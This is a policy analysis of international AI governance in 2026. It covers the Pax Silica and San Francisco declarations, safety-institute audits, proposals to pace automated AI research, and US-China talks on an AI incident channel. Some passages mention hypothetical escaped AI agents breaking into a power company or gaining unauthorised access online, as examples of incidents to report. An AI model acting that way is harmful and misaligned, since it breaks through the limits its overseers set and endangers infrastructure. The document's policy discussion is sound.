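The wording of the Pax Silica declaration has become milder. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reproduces the original, in which the signatories wanted to reduce "coercive dependencies" and keep sensitive technology out of the control of "countries or entities of concern". A later version, the Lithuanian government's *Pax Silica Declaration*, refers instead to "excessive" dependencies and drops the mentions of countries of concern and President Trump. The milder wording probably helped the initiative attract members, but a joint boundary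 needs precise language, which states may be slower to sign.

#### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, ten Pax Silica members signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. In the text, which Tulsa Today printed in full, the signatories call protecting the supply chain "a shared endeavor" and define what they want to protect.

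One category, "sensitive technologies", covers the goods, software, materials and knowledge essential to AI supply chains, and the means of producing them. An item qualifies if acquiring it could give hostile actors a meaningful military or intelligence advantage or undue economic leverage, or if its unauthorised transfer or misuse could seriously threaten the signatories' security. The other category, "critical infrastructure", includes the ports, energy systems, communications and digital platforms that those supply chains depend on.

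The declaration does not limit AI models or require anyone to test them. Its definition of sensitive technology includes software and knowledge, so it could well cover model weights, and a government might argue that protecting weights from "misuse" includes checking what the model can do. But the signatories undertake only to safeguard such technologies, and the rest of the text is about theft, hostile control and disruption. A developer could protect its weights perfectly and still lose control of the model. 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese-language report, adds that the signatories have no common list of controlled technologies and no binding joint export restrictions.

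The signatories also resolved to set up working groups. The five proposed groups would cover pro-innovation policy, the use of AI in important sectors, supply-chain cooperation, "safe harbors" and supply-chain security hubs, and AI security and resilience. The last group would be the natural place to discuss incident notification or common audits. The groups were still proposals on 18 November, when WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026) reported that officials had discussed what they could deliver within six months.

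Pax Silica's other main text leans against stricter rules. According to ITIF, 35 countries had signed its AI Opportunity Statement by August. In Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, the signatories support "pro-innovation regulation" and a "pro-growth regulatory environment". The statement mentions testing only as something that builders and others should be free to do. It does not forbid compulsory audits, but a government that proposed them could expect opponents to cite it.

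Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge of Pax Silica, sees some danger in advanced models. The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) quotes him as saying that officials view danger "through the prism of threats to our critical infrastructure and cyber security". He added that the United States had carefully managed the release of its most advanced models so that partners did not come under attack. This concern is narrower than loss of control, but it would justify sharing incident reports, because an escaped agent that breaks into a power company is a cyber threat regardless of why it does so.

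#### Which Europeans have signed

Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were due to sign the San Francisco Declaration within days, according to a Financial Times report that Anews cited. By early December, no public report showed that any of them had signed. All four had already joined Pax Silica itself, Sweden in March and the others in June, according to *Pax Silica* on Kris Yotam's wiki and Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026).

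观察者网 reports that some EU members consider the proposed US rules too broad and worry about their freedom to regulate technology, though the Europeans may simply be slow to sign. The Dutch are also in a dispute with Washington over ASML, which was already under way when they joined Pax Silica (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*). Without the Netherlands and Taiwan, the ten signatories lack the only maker of EUV machines and the main producer of advanced processors.

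### The network of AI safety institutes

Several governments can accept one audit certificate only if it means the same thing to all of them. Much of the technical work could be done by an international network of government institutes that ten countries and the European Union agreed to create in Seoul in May 2024. The network has since become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which published the guidance on automated testing.

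Writing for the Atlantic Council in 2024, Courtney Lang pointed out that specialists did not agree on how a "frontier" model differs from an "advanced" one, or on what counts as red teaming. These definitions would determine whether an order for 100,000 chips needed an audit. Lang wanted the institutes to concentrate on common measures of risk and take their work to international standards bodies. She also thought they could share data and equipment and help train specialists.

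The institutes could also test the auditors. Two of them could examine the same model separately, compare their results with the auditor's, and publish how often the results differed. The institutes could also supply the technical panel that proposes new thresholds.

The network cannot compel a developer to cooperate or a state to refuse a shipment. It includes the United States, Japan and South Korea, but not Taiwan or the Gulf states, and the Netherlands takes part only through the European Union. It also seems better for the institutes to set the tests and check the auditors, and for export authorities to decide on licences. Developers now give some institutes access voluntarily, and they would have a strong reason to stop if a bad result could block their next shipment of chips.

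### "Pacing the Frontier" and what should trigger a limit

On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier developers published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported 1,134 signatures on the first day, and Willison later gave the number as 1,324. The signatories include Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

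They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they do not want a pause. That may explain why rivals signed the same text. The text leaves open almost every choice a joint boundary requires, including the threshold and the penalty.

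Fist and colleagues tried to fill some of these gaps the following week in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (2026). They divide pacing into two steps. The government would first specify when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks, then give any developer that crossed that threshold incentives to move resources away from the riskiest research. Clark (2026) writes in *Import AI 468* that the developer could use its chips and staff to spread existing AI more widely or to make further automation safer.

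This would cost less than a halt, because developers could keep earning money from their chips, but it would be harder to verify. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and must move 40,000 of them from automated research to serving customers. The number of chips at the site would stay the same, and the electricity bill might too. Inspectors would need to know what the chips were computing, which current methods cannot reliably show. Fist and colleagues therefore want the United States to speed up work on verification technology, so that parties who distrust each other can make agreements.

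Fist and colleagues think there is evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but they are less sure how much this would accelerate AI or how severe the risks would be. They are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the harm, especially if the government regulates badly. The Institute for Progress also calls the term "pacing" vague and warns that a slowdown could delay economic growth and new cures. However, Fist and colleagues fear that a government that prepares nothing may respond to public anger with crude measures, such as broad bans on new data centres.

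Because of these doubts, they propose only measures that meet five criteria. A measure should target activities that could do serious and irreversible harm, slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and impose little burden or be useful even if the danger turns out to be small. It should not put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, or create a regulator that others could easily misuse.

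Incident notification and mutual recognition of audits could probably meet all five criteria. Conditional supply may not meet the second, since most of the chips in a large order might serve ordinary customers. Suppliers could reduce this problem by requiring an audit only for chips intended for frontier training or automated research, but buyers would then have a reason to misdescribe their plans. A permanent limit on training would fail the third criterion if the danger proved small, because it would delay useful models needlessly. A limit that begins only when developers cross a threshold would be easier to defend, but states would have to build the means of checking it before knowing whether they would need them.

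## What keeps states from agreeing

The leading AI developers are American and Chinese, so a limit on training would achieve little unless both governments accepted it. Their presidents met three times in 2026. They agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but they have not agreed to limit anything.

### What Washington and Beijing want

President Trump wants the United States to stay ahead. "Whoever wins SI wins," he said on 20 November, according to the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). A day earlier, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he had said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" that could control or stifle the technology. He also called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements", according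 to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has handled much of the AI diplomacy with China, calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

President Xi Jinping has called for both coordination with the United States and wider rules on AI. He told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). In September he had asked for "moderate competition" (Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026)). Dawn reported in November 2025 that he was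 promoting a global body to govern AI, and EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that he called for shared technical standards this July. Asked about the San Francisco Declaration, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China opposed closed and exclusive groupings (VOA (2026)). But China has a network of its own, having formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July, mainly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026).

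Trump objects to global rules, so he could still accept a bilateral deal with China. But Washington and Beijing, like rival companies, would probably want different limits. A shared cap on training compute would let Chinese developers catch up, while a shared limit on its growth would leave China in second place. Cui Fan, a Beijing economist quoted in Global Times, thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its advantage.

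### What the two have agreed

In November 2023 Xi and President Biden agreed to hold government talks on AI, but did not make clear what form the talks would take or what they would cover (Carnegie Endowment (2023)). A year later they agreed that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons. The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing* reports that little else followed until May 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to open a dialogue on AI. Stan (2026) points out in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that nobody signed anything. But a contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* counted the first steps towards joint institutions among the summit's profound achievements.

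In September, after a summit in Washington, the US and Chinese governments published nearly matching texts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in or by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. The Greek technology site InfoCom notes that the White House gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would count or what each side would disclose. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

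Trump and Xi met again for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump and Bessent described results that do not appear in China's account of the meeting.

| Subject | China's account of Shenzhen | What Trump or Bessent said | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | No mention | Bessent, 10 November: the two countries are establishing one | A start date, a threshold and a public sign that it works |
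| Testing methods | No mention | Bessent, 10 November: he expects the two sides to exchange them | Any public sign that they have |
| Joint guardrails | No mention; a general call to guard against risks | Trump, 20 November: he and Xi agreed to set some | A text, a timetable and Chinese confirmation |
| Humans in military decisions | AI must always remain under human control; no mention of the military | Bessent, 20 November: the presidents agreed on this | A written commitment, definitions and a way to check |

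Trump said he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what the guardrails would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them. According to CNA, he also told Fox News that both leaders wanted moderate regulation for safety. Xinhua's longer Chinese-language text records only that Trump asked for more cooperation on farm goods, energy and super intelligence. The two leaders may have agreed to more in private, but it is hard for either to enforce a commitment that only one of them has described.

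Bessent's remarks on military AI contain two different promises. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first would cover a drone choosing a target, but the second might not. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Even an officer who approved 100 machine-selected targets in ten minutes, spending six seconds on each, would count as "involved". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

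### Why the incident channel is not yet working

In mid-November, VOA cited a Reuters report that the channel was not yet operating and that the two governments still relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described an agreement in principle to explore such a mechanism, which is weaker than the September promise to establish one. No public report by early December showed that the channel had opened.

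The United States also planned to exchange test methods with China, but no public report shows that either side has done so. Bessent said "we also expect to exchange" testing practices, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), an article from a Russian state outlet. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) places the promise at a gala in New York on 10 November.

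In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo explains that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need a common threshold and technical staff to handle the warnings. The FRONTIER Act would require US companies to report such incidents, but Congress has not yet passed it.

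Specialists do not agree on the threshold either. Triolo suggests one trigger could be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to a website or other online resource in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the victim were Chinese, an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which did little economic damage, would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's. Triolo's threshold would give earlier warning but might produce so many reports that officials miss the important ones. Technical staff could exchange routine reports and alert the two leaders only in the most serious cases, such as an incident affecting the systems that control nuclear weapons.

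### Cheating and spying

Each government has reason to fear that the other would keep training in secret, as in the pause-or-race example, and a state can hide far more than a company can. Suspicion was high before the talks began. According to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026), a White House memo had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies.

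The longer cheating goes undetected, the more a state can gain from it. Suppose two states pause a type of training, and inspectors have a 50% chance each month of discovering a secret run. The run would go undetected for two months on average. If the monthly chance were 10%, the average would be ten months, and 100,000 H100s would need only about five months to reach 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Until detection improves, the two governments would do better to start with promises that neither gains much by breaking. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that experts see room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, despite the accusations of theft.

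Inspections that expose secrets are a harder problem. A trusted cluster could protect model weights, but a register of chips might embarrass China. A complete register would include any chips smuggled into the country, and American prosecutors could use it as evidence. The United States could promise not to bring charges or impose sanctions over chips declared by a certain date. Congress might object that this rewarded smugglers, but inspectors would get a much better count of China's chips.

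Even an incident report can reveal sensitive information. If Washington told Beijing how an escaped AI agent had entered a power company's network, it would also reveal a way into that network. The warning could instead describe what the agent does and how to block it. Triolo thinks the channel could survive periods of high tension only if the two sides protect sensitive information.

### Chip controls and chip sales

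The US government announced its November chip rule three days before the Shenzhen meeting. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the rule. Trump had put off tougher limits because, as he told reporters, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there". Beijing has since announced its own controls. A German investor article, *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), reports that Chinese companies will need permits to export certain robots and their key components from 29 December.

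Chinese officials can reasonably suspect that Washington uses safety as an excuse to hold China back. American officials can reply that China may later use chips bought from American companies to train the models Washington fears. The two governments could reduce this distrust by agreeing not to use incident reports to enforce export controls. Washington could also publish the conditions under which it would relax or tighten those controls, so that China could expect something in return for accepting inspections.

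It is less clear how much China would give up for chips. Trump wants to sell China only older chips, and he suggested to Fox News that Nvidia's Blackwell chips might qualify in two or three years. Bessent says there has been a "paucity of orders" for Nvidia's second-tier H200 because Chinese companies are building their own supply. If he is right, only the newest chips, which Washington least wants to sell, would be a strong inducement.

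Commercial interests also divide the American government. KJZZ reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling chips to China, while Bessent takes a harder line. Trump accepts part of Lutnick's argument, saying that China will make its own chips if the United States doesn't sell them. Chinese chipmakers also have a commercial interest in export controls, which keep a strong competitor out of their home market. A limit only on frontier training would threaten these interests less than a limit on chips, because companies could still use most chips to serve customers.

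Division within Washington makes negotiation harder. The economist Guo Shan told CNA that Chinese officials see an internal fight there and "don't really know who they can talk to". She thinks the chance of safety talks has probably shrunk since the scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. A negotiator with authority over both safety and export controls would help. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University similarly says in The Straits Times that frequent summits are valuable when they build institutions that can settle disputes without the presidents.

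### How large the danger is

The two governments can both favor a joint slowdown without agreeing on the exact size of the risk. Suppose a government values winning the race at 10 units and a disaster at minus 100. It should prefer a joint slowdown if it thinks racing adds more than 10 percentage points to the chance of disaster. If one government estimated 12 points and the other 60, both would still want to slow down, but a government that estimated 2 would race.

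Trump's public statements suggest his estimate is low, although he said on 20 November that the technology "may be too super". Others in Washington disagree, including Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress who wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, by which she means AI far more capable than people. Xi speaks of human control more consistently, but China has not publicly offered to slow its developers.

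Shared evidence might bring the estimates closer together. Each government could run the same test on its own models and tell the other whether any had crossed an agreed level, without handing over the models. This would give honest officials on both sides a common set of facts, though it would not catch a government that lied. Liao sees a similar gap in military AI, where he says there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an error could start or escalate a war. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks, but he thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can now produce.

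### Divisions inside a US-led coalition

A coalition led by Washington would depend on a government that often changes its terms. On 20 November Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad and announced penalties for those that tried. If he carries this out, the Gulf states, India and Malaysia would lose much of what they hope to gain from working with the United States. Written guarantees of supply, which Washington could withdraw only for stated reasons, would make membership more attractive.

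Taiwan has the most to fear from a deal between Washington and Beijing. Trump has called arms sales to the island "a very good negotiating chip", and in September a White House review was holding up a package worth more than $14 billion, according to the Heritage Foundation (2026). In Shenzhen, Xi warned the United States to handle Taiwan correctly, and Trump said he does not support Taiwanese independence. If Taiwan joined an AI agreement as a state, China would probably refuse to take part. Taiwan could join under another status, as it did at the World Trade Organization, where it is a separate customs territory. But that would not protect it from a bargain that others made without consulting it.

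The Gulf states and India mostly want AI for growth. NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* predicts that India will side with Washington on growth and technology while defending the needs of developing countries. Both India and the Gulf states could see a training limit as a rule that keeps the current leaders ahead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 addressed a similar complaint by promising states without nuclear weapons access to peaceful nuclear technology. An AI agreement could likewise guarantee chips for ordinary services to any member that accepted audits.

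Legally, the European Union could hardly accept an American audit as equal to its own checks while the White House Accord remains voluntary. The AI Act also excludes systems used only for military purposes, and member states issue most export licences. A coalition would therefore need the European Commission's agreement on audits and the Dutch government's agreement on exports of ASML's machines. It could ask less of both by sharing test results and letting each authority draw its own legal conclusions.

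### Allies first or rivals first

The United States and its allies could agree on a limit first and then use their position in the supply chain to make others accept it. They could begin without China's consent and find the faults in their audits among governments that already cooperate. But Beijing would probably see such a coalition as the kind of exclusive grouping it opposes, and might respond by restricting rare earths. The coalition's leverage would also weaken as Chinese companies replaced foreign chips and machines. And the allies can do little without Washington, whose own companies they would have to restrain.

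The other strategy starts with an agreement between Washington and Beijing. It would cover most of the leading developers and answer the American objection that restraint would let China win. It could also move quickly, because Trump and Xi meet often. But they might settle for a vague promise that nobody can check, or Trump might give up chip controls in return for it. Allies might learn of the terms afterwards, and developers might move to countries that had not signed. The agreement could also depend too much on two people. Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but Democrats take control of Congress in January. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told CNA that time to preserve the truce is running out.

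Whether to start with rivals or allies depends on the kind of boundary. Incident warnings should start between the United States and China, because warnings require little trust and a misunderstanding between these two states would be the most dangerous. Audits and conditional supply should start with allies, who could apply them to American developers first and let any state join on the same terms. That would make it harder for Beijing to claim that the scheme exists only to contain China. A limit on training would require both rivals and allies to take part, and the allies should not give up control over machines and chips before they can verify what they get in return.

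As of early December, Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit of major economies near Miami on 14 and 15 December (Gândul, *Trump confirmă participarea Rusiei la summitul G20 de la Miami*, 2026). As host, the United States has cut the G20's working groups from 16 to four and put deregulation near the top of the agenda, which leaves little room for a wider agreement on AI limits. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, reported in July that sources expected the summit to serve mainly as a setting for the two presidents' meeting. Press reports list AI regulation among their topics, alongside trade and Taiwan, and the trade truce expires less than four weeks after the summit.
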